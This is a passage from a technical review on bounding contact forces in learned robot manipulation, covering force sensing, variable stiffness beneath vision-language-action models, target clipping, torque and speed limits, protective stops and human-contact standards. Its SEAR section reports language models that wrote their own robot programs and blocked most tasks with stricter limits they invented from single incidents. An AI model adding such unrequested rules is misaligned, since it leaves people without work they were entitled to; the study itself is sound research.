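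The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations, so causal confusion remains a hypothesis here. One test would be to repaint or remove the yellow boxes and see whether the unnecessary retreats stop. Another would be to collect many more demonstrations, which should weaken accidental associations but would not supply the missing information.

If accidental cues are the main problem, more varied demonstrations could fix much of it without new sensors. If the images do not contain the information, the robot needs either a way to measure contact or a low-level controller that limits force independently of the policy.

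The cabinet study did not compare its policies with a more compliant controller, so it does not show how well a controller like that would work. The team proposes a related comparison for future work, in which a learned planner uses vision and position while a controller beneath it responds to force. Until someone runs that comparison, force input may have helped on this task partly because the arm was not softer.

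### Force input on top of a compliant controller

*FILIC* (Ge, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested force input on an arm that already had impedance control. Its ACT-based policy produces target poses 25 times per second, and an impedance controller with fixed stiffness and damping turns them into motor torques 2,000 times per second.

Many affordable arms have no force sensor at the wrist, so FILIC estimates the force at the hand from the joints:

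F_ext = (Jᵀ)⁺ (τ_measured − τ_expected)

Here τ_measured contains the torques measured at the joints, and τ_expected contains the torques the arm would need for its present motion if it touched nothing, as computed by a simulation running in step with the real arm. The difference between the two is due to contact, apart from errors in the model. J is the Jacobian, a matrix that relates joint motion to hand motion, and the pseudo-inverse of its transpose, (Jᵀ)⁺, converts this difference into a force and a turning moment at the hand. The team checked the estimate by hanging known weights from a stationary arm, so its accuracy during fast motion or impact is untested.

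They compared three versions of the policy, all of which received camera images and the position of the hand. One received nothing else, one also received the raw joint torques, and one received the estimated force instead of the torques. The table gives the number of successes.

| Task | Trials per version | Position only | With joint torques | With estimated force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in hole (simulated) | 50 | 34 | 40 | 45 |
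| Plug adapter | 30 | 14 | 19 | 24 |
| Emergency stop button | 30 | 13 | 18 | 25 |
| C-clamp | 30 | 9 | 19 | 23 |
| Bottle cap | 30 | 8 | 21 | 24 |

Force input raised the success rate on every task even though the arm was compliant in all three versions, so a compliant controller did not make force readings redundant. The estimated force was easier for the policy to use than the raw torques, although both come from the same joint sensors. With estimated force, the policy succeeded in only three to seven more trials per task than with raw torques, but it did better on all five tasks.

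The failures without force input resemble those in the cabinet. For the plug adapter, 20 of the 30 demonstrations included corrections after contact, and the operator's hand-held controller vibrated faster as the force increased. Yet the position-only policy often could not recover once the adapter was misaligned sideways. Chen and colleagues proposed adding demonstrations of recovery to fix jammed plugs, but these may help little if the policy lacks the force signal that guided the operator.

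Results from the emergency stop button task give some support to the simpler explanation of the cabinet results. The robot had to twist the button to "on", then press it back to "off" only if it had started in the "off" position. Without force input, whether the policy made the final press seemed largely random, regardless of the starting position. A policy that lacks the relevant information would behave this way even if it had learned no misleading cue.

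None of these results shows that force input made contact gentler. Ge and colleagues describe FILIC as safer and more compliant than the alternatives, but they report success rates and representative force traces and do not compare contact forces between the versions. On two of the tasks, the versions that performed better probably applied more force. The position-only policy often left the clamp or the bottle cap too loose, so a version that succeeded had to keep turning against rising resistance.

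The cabinet study gives more direct evidence on excessive force because its failures and failed reactions depend on measured thresholds, but that evidence comes from one task and one arm. FILIC covers more tasks and includes a compliant controller, but the controller's stiffness never changed during a task, so the policy could respond to a rise in estimated force only by moving its target pose.

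## Variable stiffness beneath vision-language-action models

Variable impedance control changes the arm's stiffness and damping as the robot works, whereas FILIC keeps them fixed. The arm can then be stiff in free space, where it has to follow its target accurately, and soft in contact, where position errors turn into force. Because these changes happen in the controller, engineers can add variable impedance control beneath an existing VLA without retraining the model.

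Engineers have usually tuned the stiffness by hand for each task. In CompliantVLA-adaptor, Zhang and colleagues instead set it with a general-purpose vision-language model, which can take into account the task and the objects' appearance.

### Three loops at different speeds

The adaptor also has a loop that runs once or twice per second, slower than the VLA at about 3 Hz and the controller at 1,000 Hz. In this loop, a separate vision-language model receives two camera images, the written instruction and the force reading. It labels the current phase as free motion, approach, contact or retreat, then proposes a stiffness for each of three directions. Its prompt specifies the highest stiffness in free motion and the lowest in contact, with less stiffness along the direction of motion than across it to keep parts aligned.

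The controller then calculates the stiffness it will use:

K = α × K_proposed

The factor α lies between 0.2 and 1 and falls when the measured force is too high. Zhang and colleagues chose this range from experience and do not give the formula that links α to the force. The controller updates α without waiting for the vision-language model, so it can soften the arm within milliseconds of a high reading. Since α never exceeds 1, the controller can't use it to raise a proposed stiffness that is too low.

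### Success rates under a 30 N limit

Zhang and colleagues tested the adaptor on eight simulated tasks from the public benchmarks LIBERO and ManiSkill. They used the VLA RDT-1B for two insertion tasks and both π0 and OpenVLA-OFT for each of the other six, which makes 14 combinations of model and task. They ran each combination with the VLA's usual controller and then with the adaptor.

In both sets of runs, a simulated wrist sensor measured the contact force, and a trial ended in failure if the force exceeded 30 N three times in a row. The average success rate rose from 9.86 percent without the adaptor to 17.29 percent with it. *Towards Safe Embodied Intelligence* (Zhang, 2026), the doctoral thesis of the study's first author, gives the result for each combination. The table shows success rates in percent without and with the adaptor.

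| Task | RDT-1B | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 4 → 12 | – | – |
| Insert a charger or shape into its slot | 0 → 0 | – | – |
| Move a bowl from a drawer to a plate | – | 34 → 42 | 30 → 12 |
| Open the middle drawer | – | 0 → 32 | 0 → 8 |
| Open the top drawer and put a bowl inside | – | 0 → 14 | 0 → 2 |
| Push a plate | – | 0 → 10 | 0 → 4 |
| Put a bowl in the bottom drawer and close it | – | 54 → 76 | 0 → 16 |
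| Put a mug in the microwave and close it | – | 14 → 4 | 2 → 10 |

Success rose in 11 combinations, fell in two and stayed at zero in one. Two of the drawer tasks with π0 account for just over half of the net gain. Many of the other changes are small, and the study does not report how many trials each combination had, so some changes may be noise.

Zhang and colleagues report that force violations often ended the baseline trials and that the adaptor significantly reduced them, but give no counts. A reduction is plausible, since success rates could hardly have risen this much under the force rule if violations had stayed as common. Even with the adaptor, more than four in five trials failed, and the results do not show how many of these involved excessive force.

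The rule also misses some high forces because it requires three violations in a row. This filters out sensor noise, but it can also filter out a short impact, such as the 140 N spike in the earlier example. The fast controller might also soften the arm before the third check. A trial counted as successful may therefore have exceeded 30 N.

On a real Franka arm, the team fine-tuned another VLA, π0.5, on 50 demonstrations per task. The robot wiped a whiteboard with a stiffness of 400 to 600 N/m and pushed a 3 kg box with 800 to 1,000 N/m. The forces stayed within the limit and changed smoothly, but the team reports no success rates for these tasks. The plotted wiping forces reach only about 10 N with or without the adaptor, so they provide little evidence of how it behaves near 30 N.

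### Choosing stiffness from earlier successes

*OmniVIC* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system by some of the same researchers, gives the vision-language model more information by including examples from successful movements in the prompt. It stores the stiffness, damping, force and velocity from these movements in a memory bank. At each update, it retrieves the five records that best match the current instruction, phase, forces and velocities.

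The team filled the bank with records from ten LIBERO tasks and tested the system on ten others, with 50 trials per task for each controller. π0 supplied the motions, and the same 30 N rule applied to both controllers. Average success rose from 27.0 percent with π0's usual controller to 61.4 percent with OmniVIC, with gains on every task. The full system succeeded 1.59 times as often as a version that applied the retrieved settings without using the vision-language model to adapt them.

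The later CompliantVLA-adaptor study includes two of these tasks and uses the same VLA. When pushing the plate, the baseline succeeded in 24 percent of trials in the OmniVIC study and 0 percent in the CompliantVLA-adaptor study. When opening the middle drawer, the baseline never succeeded in either study, while OmniVIC succeeded in 10 percent of trials and CompliantVLA-adaptor in 32 percent. The set-ups evidently differed in ways that affect the results, so success rates can't safely be compared between the studies.

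Neither simulation tested a constant but lower stiffness, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from varying the stiffness rather than lowering it. The baseline stiffness reported in the OmniVIC study is also hard to interpret. At the stated 150 N/m, a steady force of 30 N requires a position error of 200 mm. The simulator may multiply the setting by the arm's effective mass, as some controllers do. With an effective mass of 3 kg, the true stiffness would be 450 N/m.

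In real-robot tests, the team compared OmniVIC, which could set the stiffness anywhere from 300 to 1,000 N/m, with constant stiffness at each end of that range. The task was to close a drawer gently. At a constant 1,000 N/m the arm pushed too hard, and at a constant 300 N/m it could not overcome the drawer's friction. OmniVIC closed the drawer in all five trials.

The plotted forces for all three settings appear to stay below 30 N, so "too hard" is relative here. In two further tests, the hand had to keep its height while moving along a path with one or two ramps in the way. OmniVIC changed the stiffness as the hand met each ramp, and the plotted forces stayed below 20 N. These traces show the mechanism working at moderate forces on a few simple tasks.

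### Why a soft arm can still press hard

At 1,000 N/m, a position error of 60 mm produces a force of 60 N. If α falls to 0.2, the stiffness falls to 200 N/m and the same error produces 12 N. But the target can keep moving, and at an error of 150 mm the force is back at 30 N. (These and the other worked examples in this section are illustrative.)

Lowering the arm's stiffness therefore slows the rise in force but does not limit it. If the target advances at 5 cm/s into an obstacle, the force reaches 30 N after 0.6 seconds at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and after 3 seconds at 200 N/m. A VLA running at 3 Hz can produce about seven more outputs in the extra 2.4 seconds. The lower stiffness prevents an excessive force if one of those outputs moves the target back, but only delays it if they all continue forward. Guaranteeing a maximum force also requires a bound on the position error.

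The 12 N figure is also optimistic, because α depends on the force that it changes. Suppose α is 1 up to 20 N and falls steadily to 0.2 at 30 N. At 12 N, this rule would restore full stiffness, so the force wouldn't stay that low. With a 60 mm error, the force and α balance at about 27 N, where α is about 0.45. A controller that recalculates α from every new reading could also swing between too stiff and too soft, so it would need to smooth the changes.

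Changing the stiffness during contact can add energy as well. Raising it from 300 to 1,000 N/m while the position error is 60 mm increases the stored energy by 1.26 J, even if neither the arm nor the target moves. The robot may release this energy as a jerk when the obstacle gives way. Zhang notes that researchers seldom measure how much rapid stiffness changes reduce the stability margin. Another method in the thesis uses an energy tank to keep a learned variable-stiffness policy stable.

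### When the arm is too soft

A softer arm needs a larger position error to exert the same force. Pushing a 3 kg box with a friction coefficient of 0.4 takes about 12 N, which requires an error of 12 mm at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and 59 mm at 200 N/m. The arm also sags when it lifts an object whose weight the controller does not compensate for. A 1 kg object pulls it down by about 10 mm at 1,000 N/m and by 49 mm at 200 N/m, which could be enough to miss a shelf or tilt a part that should be level.

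Adding variable stiffness beneath a trained policy creates a further problem, because the policy's targets suit the stiffness of the arm used for the demonstrations. A target that pressed a plug with 10 N at 1,000 N/m produces only 2 N at 200 N/m, which is too little to insert the plug.

The policy might respond by moving its targets further, if it has learned to. If the targets stay close to the demonstrated ones, the robot pushes gently and fails at the task. If the policy keeps moving them further, the softer arm eventually presses as hard as a stiffer one would, and stores more energy in doing so. This might explain some failures with CompliantVLA-adaptor, including the two combinations where success fell, but the study does not analyse them.

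### When the model misreads an unfamiliar scene

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a vision-language model may not generalise well to unfamiliar objects or surroundings. They point out that its slow response is not critical to safety, because the fast controller handles abnormal contact. This is a good reason to keep the model and the controller separate, but the controller can correct only some of the model's mistakes.

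Suppose the gripper catches on an object outside the camera's view, and the model misclassifies the contact as free motion. It proposes a stiffness of 1,000 N/m instead of, say, 300 N/m. The fast controller detects the rising force and reduces the stiffness, but only to 200 N/m. With the correct label, it could have gone down to 60 N/m. The model's mistake limits how far the controller can soften the arm, even when the controller works perfectly.

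If the model instead outputs a stiffness that is too low, nothing in the fast loop raises it. The arm may lag behind its target or fail to keep a part aligned until the next update, which may again set the stiffness too low.

The right stiffness can also depend on direction. The prompt for CompliantVLA-adaptor specifies a stiffer arm across the direction of motion, which keeps a well-aligned plug aligned. But if the plug is 5 mm off to one side, a sideways stiffness of 1,000 N/m produces 5 N, the same sideways force that jammed the peg in the earlier example. A controller that responds only near the 30 N limit would leave the stiffness unchanged. A remote center compliance has low sideways stiffness, which lets the tip shift sideways.

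OmniVIC's prompt has a different instruction for the direction of motion, which is to increase stiffness when overcoming resistance. That suits a sticky drawer but not a jammed plug, so the model has to recognise the kind of resistance, often from images that look the same in both cases. Retrieved examples could mislead the model because the memory bank contains only successes. The forces and velocities recorded during a firm push that opened a drawer may closely match those of a push against a jam.

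The safety benefit of the vision-language model is therefore uncertain where unplanned corrective motions are most common. Neither study deliberately tested the model with a wrong phase label or a misleading scene. Measuring peak forces in such tests would show how much protection the fast controller provides by itself.

### Predicting stiffness and target together

Learning the targets and the stiffness together is one way to avoid a mismatch between them. *CompVLA* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2026) extends π0 to predict a path for the hand, a stiffness, and a virtual displacement that shifts the target into the surface to produce the intended force.

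The team derived the training values from forces recorded during demonstrations. Along the contact force, the stiffness is 500 N/m for forces below 1 N and falls steadily to 200 N/m at 15 N. Perpendicular to it, the stiffness stays at 500 N/m. The virtual displacement is the demonstrated force divided by the stiffness, so a 15 N press at 200 N/m gives a displacement of 75 mm.

Lower stiffness makes the force less sensitive to position errors. If the surface is 20 mm nearer than expected, a 15 N press becomes 19 N, whereas an arm with a fixed stiffness of 500 N/m would press with 25 N. But CompVLA doesn't use a force sensor when it runs, so it can't soften the arm when the force is unexpectedly high. An error of 75 mm would still double the force to 30 N.

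Kim and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations per task and ran three sets of 20 trials for each VLA. CompVLA erased 92.9 percent of the letters on a whiteboard, compared with 17.8 percent for the original π0, and tipped a box over in 73.3 percent of trials, compared with 31.7 percent. The position-only policies, which ran at the highest stiffness CompVLA could use, typically failed by losing contact or pressing so hard that the robot's built-in safety stop ended the trial. The team does not report how often each type of failure occurred.

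On a third task, pressing a small button on a cup dispenser, CompVLA succeeded in 35 percent of trials and π0 in 45 percent. The gap seems to come from reaching the button, which CompVLA did slightly less often than π0 when the two stages were tested separately. Once the hand was in place, CompVLA pressed the button successfully in 92.5 percent of trials, against 67.5 percent for π0. Kim and colleagues conclude that their method can't fully compensate for large errors in the path. Such errors also produce the greatest forces when something is in the way.

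Removing the virtual displacement but keeping the predicted stiffness reduced whiteboard success from 96 to 7 percent in a ten-trial test. The soft arm pressed too lightly to erase, which confirms that stiffness and target need to match. On the box-tipping task, fixing the stiffness at 500 N/m but keeping the displacements the policy had predicted for a softer arm reduced successes from seven to four out of ten. At that stiffness, a 75 mm displacement meant to give 15 N gives 37.5 N. Kim and colleagues take the result as support for variable stiffness, but it shows more clearly that a mismatch reduces success than that varying the stiffness improves it.

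Some tasks may need only two stiffness levels. *Residual Compliant Policy* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used a high level for free motion and a low one for contact. The operator tuned the low level and switched between the two during the demonstrations, and the policy learned when to switch. Because the two levels were fixed, the team could also schedule each transition to meet a known condition for stability.

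On 40 hard trials, which included unfamiliar object positions, shoves and heavier objects, the two-level policy succeeded 35 times. A version that varied its stiffness continuously succeeded 33 times. The difference is too small to rank them, but there was no sign that continuous variation helped. The team then trained a second policy in simulation, with a penalty for excessive force, to correct the first one's target positions without changing the stiffness. The combined policy succeeded in all 40 trials. In the standard tests, it also reduced the average peak force from 10.0 to 8.5 N when flipping a cube.

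Moving the target thus improved both success and force with the stiffness levels unchanged. However, the tasks involved only pushing and flipping, and Jiang and colleagues warn that using a single stiffness for all directions may be too limiting for insertion.

### Learning when to retreat

SRL-VIC, another method in Zhang's thesis, combines variable stiffness with a trained recovery policy. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error. A safety critic estimates risk, and the recovery policy provides actions to escape danger. In the example task, the robot explores a maze by touch, without a camera, as someone might when feeding a cable through a wall.

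A recovery policy can move the target back and remove the position error, which lowering the stiffness can't do. Its motions are also more deliberate than those of an imitation policy trained without examples of retreating. But the recovery policy is learned too, so its actions may be unreliable in contacts unlike those in its training. The risk estimate can fail in the same situations, and then the retreat may start too late or not at all.

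### The rest of the arm

All of these methods set the stiffness at the hand, but the forearm and elbow can hit things too. Before VLAs were in use, Shaw, Abbatematteo and Konidaris (2021) observed in *RMPs for Safe Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Manipulation* that a policy cannot account for the position of the rest of the arm if it sets only the hand's motion and stiffness.

A lever shows how much the forces can differ. Suppose an obstacle blocks a single rotating link halfway between its joint and the hand at its end. If the controller pulls the hand toward its target with 30 N, the link presses on the obstacle with 60 N, because the obstacle is half as far from the joint. Nothing touches the hand, so a force sensor at the wrist reads almost zero and α stays at 1. Estimating contact from the joint torques, as FILIC does, could reveal the force, but the controller would still need a rule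 for responding to it.

Shaw and colleagues added a layer called RMP-VICES that represents points along the whole arm. The layer slows any point that moves toward a known obstacle and keeps the joints away from their limits. In simulation, they trained policies with and without the layer, then placed two new spherical obstacles at random in each of 100 trials per task. The layer reduced the number of trials that ended in a collision from 56 to 25 for following a path, from 61 to 5 for opening a door, and from 93 to 19 for pushing a block.

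The protective layer reduced the average reward for opening the door by more than a third, partly because it prevented the arm from holding its elbow straight up. It also required careful tuning and did not formally guarantee that the arm would avoid collisions. More importantly for unfamiliar scenes, it assumed perfect knowledge of every obstacle's position and shape, which a robot reaching into a packed cabinet does not have.

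## Limits on target distance, torque and speed, and the protective stop

Lowering the stiffness does not by itself cap the contact force. A controller can cap it by also limiting how far the target may get from the arm's measured pose. *SERL* (Luo et al., 2024) presents a software package for reinforcement learning on real robots that includes this limit. A policy in training will sometimes send a target deep inside a table, and the robot has to withstand the contact without damage.

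The SERL policy outputs ten targets per second and the controller runs 1,000 times per second, so each target lasts for 100 controller steps. At every step, the controller compares the target with the measured pose. If the position error exceeds a clip distance Δ, the controller uses a target at distance Δ instead. The spring force then cannot exceed:

F_max = K × Δ

With a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and a clip distance of 10 mm, the maximum spring force is 10 N, however far away the policy's own target is. This and the other worked examples in this section are illustrative. The arm that pressed with 40 N in the earlier example, while finishing an old action chunk, would press with 10 N. The clip also limits the energy stored in the spring to 0.05 J, whereas an unclipped error of 30 mm would store 0.45 J. If a controller clips each of the three axes separately, the combined force can reach about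 17 N along a diagonal.

Luo and colleagues explain why they did not choose a simpler restriction. Lower stiffness would make the arm less accurate. Limiting the policy's own steps would also bound the force, but some circuit boards tolerate so little force that Δ must be on the order of micrometres, and a policy that moved a few micrometres at a time would take far too long to reach the board. A force sensor adds noise and needs calibration, and a force threshold does not determine how the robot should move to stay below it.

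To check the controller, the team commanded the hand to move into a hard surface and keep going. In the log, the controller kept the target close to the arm during contact and did not hinder a fast movement through free space. The log includes positions but not forces. Luo and colleagues call this limit on target distance crucial for learning contact-rich tasks, but their experiments do not include a version without it.

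### What the bound leaves out

The full bound in SERL has a second term for damping:

F_max = KΔ + 2DΔf

Here f is the controller's frequency. In the worst case, the error changes from −Δ to +Δ in a single step, or by 2Δ in 1/f seconds. With a 10 mm clip at 1,000 Hz, that is 20 m/s. At the earlier example's damping of 77 N·s/m, the second term is 1,540 N. This is a mathematical upper bound rather than an expected force, because no arm moves this fast and SERL smooths the target before clipping it. But if a controller calculates damping from changes in the position error, a sudden jump in the target can still cause a brief force spike well above 10 N.

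CRISP, a later set of open-source controllers, avoids this problem. According to learnsyslab's *Getting started controller details*, its damping depends only on the arm's measured velocity. When an obstacle stops the arm, the damping force drops to zero, and the remaining force is within the static bound of 10 N.

With this kind of damping, the clip also limits speed. In free space, a spring force of at most 10 N pulls against 77 N·s/m of damping, so the arm can't move faster than about 13 cm/s. Luo and colleagues say the clip does not hinder free movement if 100 times Δ is at least as long as the policy's largest step. This looser condition allows steps of 1 m for a 10 mm clip, but it ignores damping and the arm's mass.

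The bound also applies to the force the controller requests, which can differ from the contact force. At 13 cm/s, the 3 kg arm in the earlier impact example would hit a hard surface with a peak force of about 70 N, seven times the static bound. If the controller overestimates or underestimates the mass of a held object by 0.5 kg, it also adds an error of about 5 N up or down.

### Retreating with a clipped target

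A clip limits the force but does not necessarily stop the policy's target from moving far past the arm. Suppose the target is 40 mm past a blocked arm when the policy starts moving it back at 5 cm/s. The force stays at 10 N for the first 0.6 seconds, until the target is within 10 mm of the arm, and only then begins to fall. If the policy uses camera images, they would show no response to the retreat during that time.

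SERL avoids the delay because its policy outputs displacements from the current pose, so a step backwards takes effect immediately. Its successor, HIL-SERL, kept the clip and added human corrections during training. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the HIL-SERL paper, shows two arms fitting a car dashboard panel. When the panel got stuck, the policy lifted both arms quickly, approached again and inserted it. The policy learned this full withdrawal through practice, without a rule prescribing it.

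The clip limits pulling force as much as pushing force. If a jammed plug needs 15 N to come out, a controller limited to 10 N can't remove it. The limit can also be too low for the task itself. When operators in Chen and colleagues' study inserted the two-pin plug with force feedback, peak forces averaged 10 N, so a 10 N limit would probably have been too low for about half of those demonstrations.

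Later software makes the clip adjustable. The README for SERL's released controller (ROS Index, *SERL Franka Controllers*) describes a script for changing the limits. CRISP includes a very stiff controller with a tight clip, but utiasDSL's *Available controllers* recommends a different impedance controller as the usual choice. HIL-SERL had no target to clip in two fast tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object, because the controller it used for them took forces directly from the policy.

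### From joint torque to contact force

Engineers can also limit the torque at each joint. The relation between joint torques and the force at the hand is:

τ = JᵀF

Here τ contains the joint torques, F is the force the hand exerts, and J is the Jacobian, as in FILIC's force estimate. The formula leaves out the torque needed to hold up and accelerate the arm. For a single joint, it reduces to torque equals force times lever arm, which is the perpendicular distance from the joint's axis to the line along which the force acts.

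A joint torque limit of 12 N·m allows a contact force of 24 N at a lever arm of 0.5 m and 120 N at 0.1 m. The lever arm changes as the robot moves, so the same torque limit permits different contact forces in different poses. When several joints contribute, the joint that reaches its limit first determines the greatest force the arm can apply in a given direction. If the arm is nearly straight and pushes along its own length, the force passes close to several joint axes, and small torques can balance a very large force.

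Manufacturers' limits are much too high to protect most objects. For the Research 3, a seven-joint arm common in laboratories, Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* lists torque limits of 87 N·m for the first four joints and 12 N·m for the last three. At a lever arm of 0.5 m, 87 N·m corresponds to a force of 174 N.

The contact force that a joint torque limit allows depends on where the arm is touched, which the robot often does not know when it reaches into clutter. For example, a controller could recalculate its torque limits for each pose to keep the force at the hand below 30 N. For a joint with a lever arm of 0.5 m to the hand, the limit would be 15 N·m. If an obstacle touches the arm 0.1 m from that joint, the same torque presses on it with 150 N.

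Limiting each joint's torque separately can also change the direction of the force at the hand. For example, an arm might have two 0.5 m links, the first pointing straight up from the shoulder and the second pointing horizontally forward from the elbow. Pushing straight down with 40 N takes 20 N·m at each joint. If the elbow is limited to 12 N·m and the shoulder still supplies 20 N·m, the blocked hand pushes down with 24 N and sideways with 16 N. A limit meant to make an insertion gentler therefore adds a sideways load, which jams plugs. Reducing both torques by the same proportion would keep the push vertical, at 24 N.

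### Speed limits

A speed limit reduces the energy of an impact, which is half the effective mass times the square of the speed. Slowing the 3 kg arm from 25 to 5 cm/s reduces this energy from 0.094 J to less than 0.004 J.

The Research 3's control interface allows hand speeds of up to 3.0 m/s, far above this range. At that speed, an effective mass of 3 kg has 13.5 J of kinetic energy.

Sustained pressing does not trigger a speed limit, because the arm is still and its measured speed is zero whether it presses with 3 N or 100 N. The limit may trigger when a stuck part comes free and the arm jerks, but by then the arm is already moving. Limiting sustained force requires a bound on the position error, the torque or the force itself.

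### What makes a research arm stop

A protective stop halts the robot automatically when a monitored value exceeds its limit. Franka Robotics' *Product Manual Franka Research 3* (2024) describes rules that each specify what to monitor, when the rule is active, and how the robot reacts. The safety-rated functions, which meet a recognised reliability standard, monitor the positions and speeds of the joints and of points on the arm and tool. They also check that the arm stays still when it should, but they do not monitor contact force.

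The reaction can be one of three kinds of stop:

- Category 0 removes power from the motors and applies the brakes immediately.
- Category 1 uses the motors to slow the arm, then applies the brakes and removes power.
- Category 2 also slows the arm with the motors, but keeps them powered and monitors that the arm stays still.

The arm travels some distance before it stops, and the manual makes the person who configures the limits responsible for allowing for this.

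Learned policies usually control the arm from an external computer, and SERL's controller does so through Franka's real-time control interface. The manual warns that this interface can't control the robot while the safety-rated limits on the position or speed of points on the arm are active. A laboratory that uses the interface therefore has to either implement such limits in its own software, which won't have the same safety rating, or keep people out of the arm's reach.

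The control interface itself aborts a motion immediately if a command breaks one of its necessary conditions, such as a maximum joint speed. Franka Robotics also provides a command that sets thresholds for detecting contacts and collisions. In the driver published by ROS, a widely used open-source robotics framework, the default lower torque thresholds during acceleration range from 20 N·m at the first joint to 12 N·m at the last. As with torque limits, the force that corresponds to a threshold depends on the pose. A threshold of 20 N·m corresponds to 40 N at a lever arm of 0.5 m and 200 N at 0.1 m.

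### Halting while in contact

Stopping the arm does not necessarily remove the contact force. Suppose the hand has compressed an object with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m by 3 mm, which takes 30 N. If the brakes lock the joints in that position, the object stays compressed and the 30 N force remains.

When the Research 3 loses power, bolts lock its joints, and according to the manual the arm sinks by a few centimetres as they engage. If the hand is above an object, the sinking arm can press harder on it, up to the load the arm's weight can exert. The joints also move slightly when the bolts release. A category 2 stop avoids the sinking, but motors that hold the arm rigidly in place can maintain the load on the object, as brakes can.

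If the gripper keeps its grip after a stop, it can go on squeezing a fragile object or a finger. If it loses power, it may drop what it is holding, and falling objects can cause injuries, according to the manual. The operator can choose whether an emergency stop cuts the gripper's power, but the better choice depends on what the gripper is holding.

The manual gives three ways to free a trapped person: unlocking individual joints with a special tool, unscrewing the arm's base, or pushing the arm away by hand. Pushing the arm overloads and damages the joints, so the manual reserves this for acute danger. Unlocking a joint can let the next part of the arm fall, so the rescuer has to support that part first.

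An impedance controller can release the load without locking the arm by moving the target to the measured pose. This removes the spring force, but a hand that was supporting something may then drop it. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, observes more generally that stopping midway through an action can create its own risks. The article is about robots that lose their authorization to act, and it recommends testing them by withdrawing authorization at random moments. Engineers could test protective stops the same way, by triggering them at random moments during insertions and measuring the force that remains.

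### Restarting from an old target

After a violation, the Research 3 does not move until someone completes the recovery procedure. For a speed violation, the operator only has to confirm a message. If a monitored point has entered a forbidden area, the operator unlocks the brakes, guides the arm out by hand and then confirms. The rule that caused the stop is inactive during recovery, and predefined recovery rules apply instead.

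Errors in the control software can be easier to clear. The version of the arm's programming library documented by ROS includes a command for automatic error recovery. If a program runs this command after every collision and then returns control to the policy, the arm could press on the same obstacle repeatedly. Even if each press is too weak to cause damage by itself, repeated pressing can still tilt or wear a part.

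The policy's target may also be out of date after recovery. Suppose an operator moves the arm 10 cm away from an obstacle, but the program still holds the target from before the stop. When an impedance controller with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m restarts, it pulls the arm toward the old target with 100 N. Limiting the target to within 10 mm of the arm's current position would reduce this to 10 N.

Franka's interface guards against part of this problem by reporting an error and stopping the motion if a program sends a joint trajectory that starts too far from the arm's actual position. For programs that send torques directly, as an external impedance controller does, the only necessary condition Franka lists is that torque changes by less than 1,000 N·m per second. A pull of 100 N at a lever arm of 0.5 m needs 50 N·m, which the controller could reach in just over 50 milliseconds without breaking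 this condition.

A safer restart sets the target to the measured pose, discards the rest of the old action chunk and gives the policy a new image before any motion. This prevents the jerk, but the policy can still repeat the original error.

### Limits written for people

The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, gives maximum forces and pressures for contact between robots and people. The limits vary by body part and are based largely on the onset of pain. The maximum sustained force on a trapped hand or finger is 140 N, and the limit is twice as high for a brief impact in which the hand can move away. The pressure limits matter because a sharp tool can injure someone at a much lower force than a broad, padded surface.

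The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, added the specification's requirements to its second part, which covers complete robot applications. A robot arm doesn't satisfy these limits by itself, because the contact depends on the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings. Franka Robotics likewise leaves the risk assessment for the finished installation to the integrator, the person or company that combines the arm with other equipment.

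The force limits for human contact do not protect objects. Brouwer and colleagues set their threshold for a plastic cup and a tea box at a net force of 26 N, less than a fifth of the 140 N allowed on a hand, so a robot could crush both without exceeding the human limit. The human limits stay the same across tasks such as inserting a plug or clearing a shelf, but engineers still have to work out which parts of the body the robot could hit.

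### Limits around a policy that writes its own rules

Engineers can also place joint, workspace and speed limits around a policy without specifying how it should do the task. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used such limits in a study of language models that write and improve their own robot programs. Each model practised five tasks on a pair of real arms for up to 12 hours per task. The team then froze the programs and tested them on scenes set up by an operator. Unlike the policies discussed so far, most of these programs contained no learned action model, but they too had to handle unplanned contacts.

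The harness, the software between the program and the arms, kept every joint within its range and each arm inside a box-shaped workspace. It also capped the arms' speed close to the table and barred each arm from a 0.25 m zone around the base of the other. It had no model of the objects on the table. Wang and colleagues examined 116 failures and partial successes to find what ended progress in each.

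| Language model | Cases | Harness refusal | Limit the model wrote | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 34 | 3 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35 | 3 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 20 | 26 | 1 |

Three quarters of the cases ended at a limit, rule or motion that the model had chosen itself. "Harness refusal" includes rejections by the motion planner and exhausted step budgets as well as safety limits. The rows are not directly comparable because the team counted each block placement separately for GPT-6 Astra's stacking program but mostly counted whole trials elsewhere.

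The models often based a permanent rule on a single incident. Fable 5.1 decided that the gripper could reach at most 0.49 m, but tilting it by 15 degrees extended its reach to 0.56 m. It also kept 0.20 m away from the parked arm, although the harness required only 0.12 m. The harness's general limits therefore blocked few tasks for two of the three models, while the models' own, more specific limits blocked many. An audit of failures can't show how many collisions either kind of limit prevented.

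Opus 5's stacking program shows that contact is hard to judge from position alone. The arm normally stopped about 3 mm from its target, and the program treated this error as a sign of contact. It raised the release height to compensate, and the correction eventually grew to between 17 and 20 mm. Cubes that fell had typically been released about 6.5 mm above the tower.

The harness did not prevent all physical damage or unwanted pushing. A grasp squeezed a real banana, the gripper pads wore through during practice, and Opus 5 knocked three of the letter blocks it needed off the table. All of this can happen inside the workspace and below the speed limit. SEAR does not measure contact force. Its audit inferred contact from the arms' recorded motion and stopping heights, so its results can't show how often the arms pressed too hard.

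## Safety filters that alter the policy's commands

A safety filter sits between the policy and the robot and changes or blocks commands that it predicts would break a restriction. Fixed limits on torque, speed or target distance apply the same way whatever the arm is doing, but a filter predicts the result of each command, so it can leave harmless commands alone and intervene before the robot reaches a limit. The prediction depends on a model of the robot and often of the objects around it.

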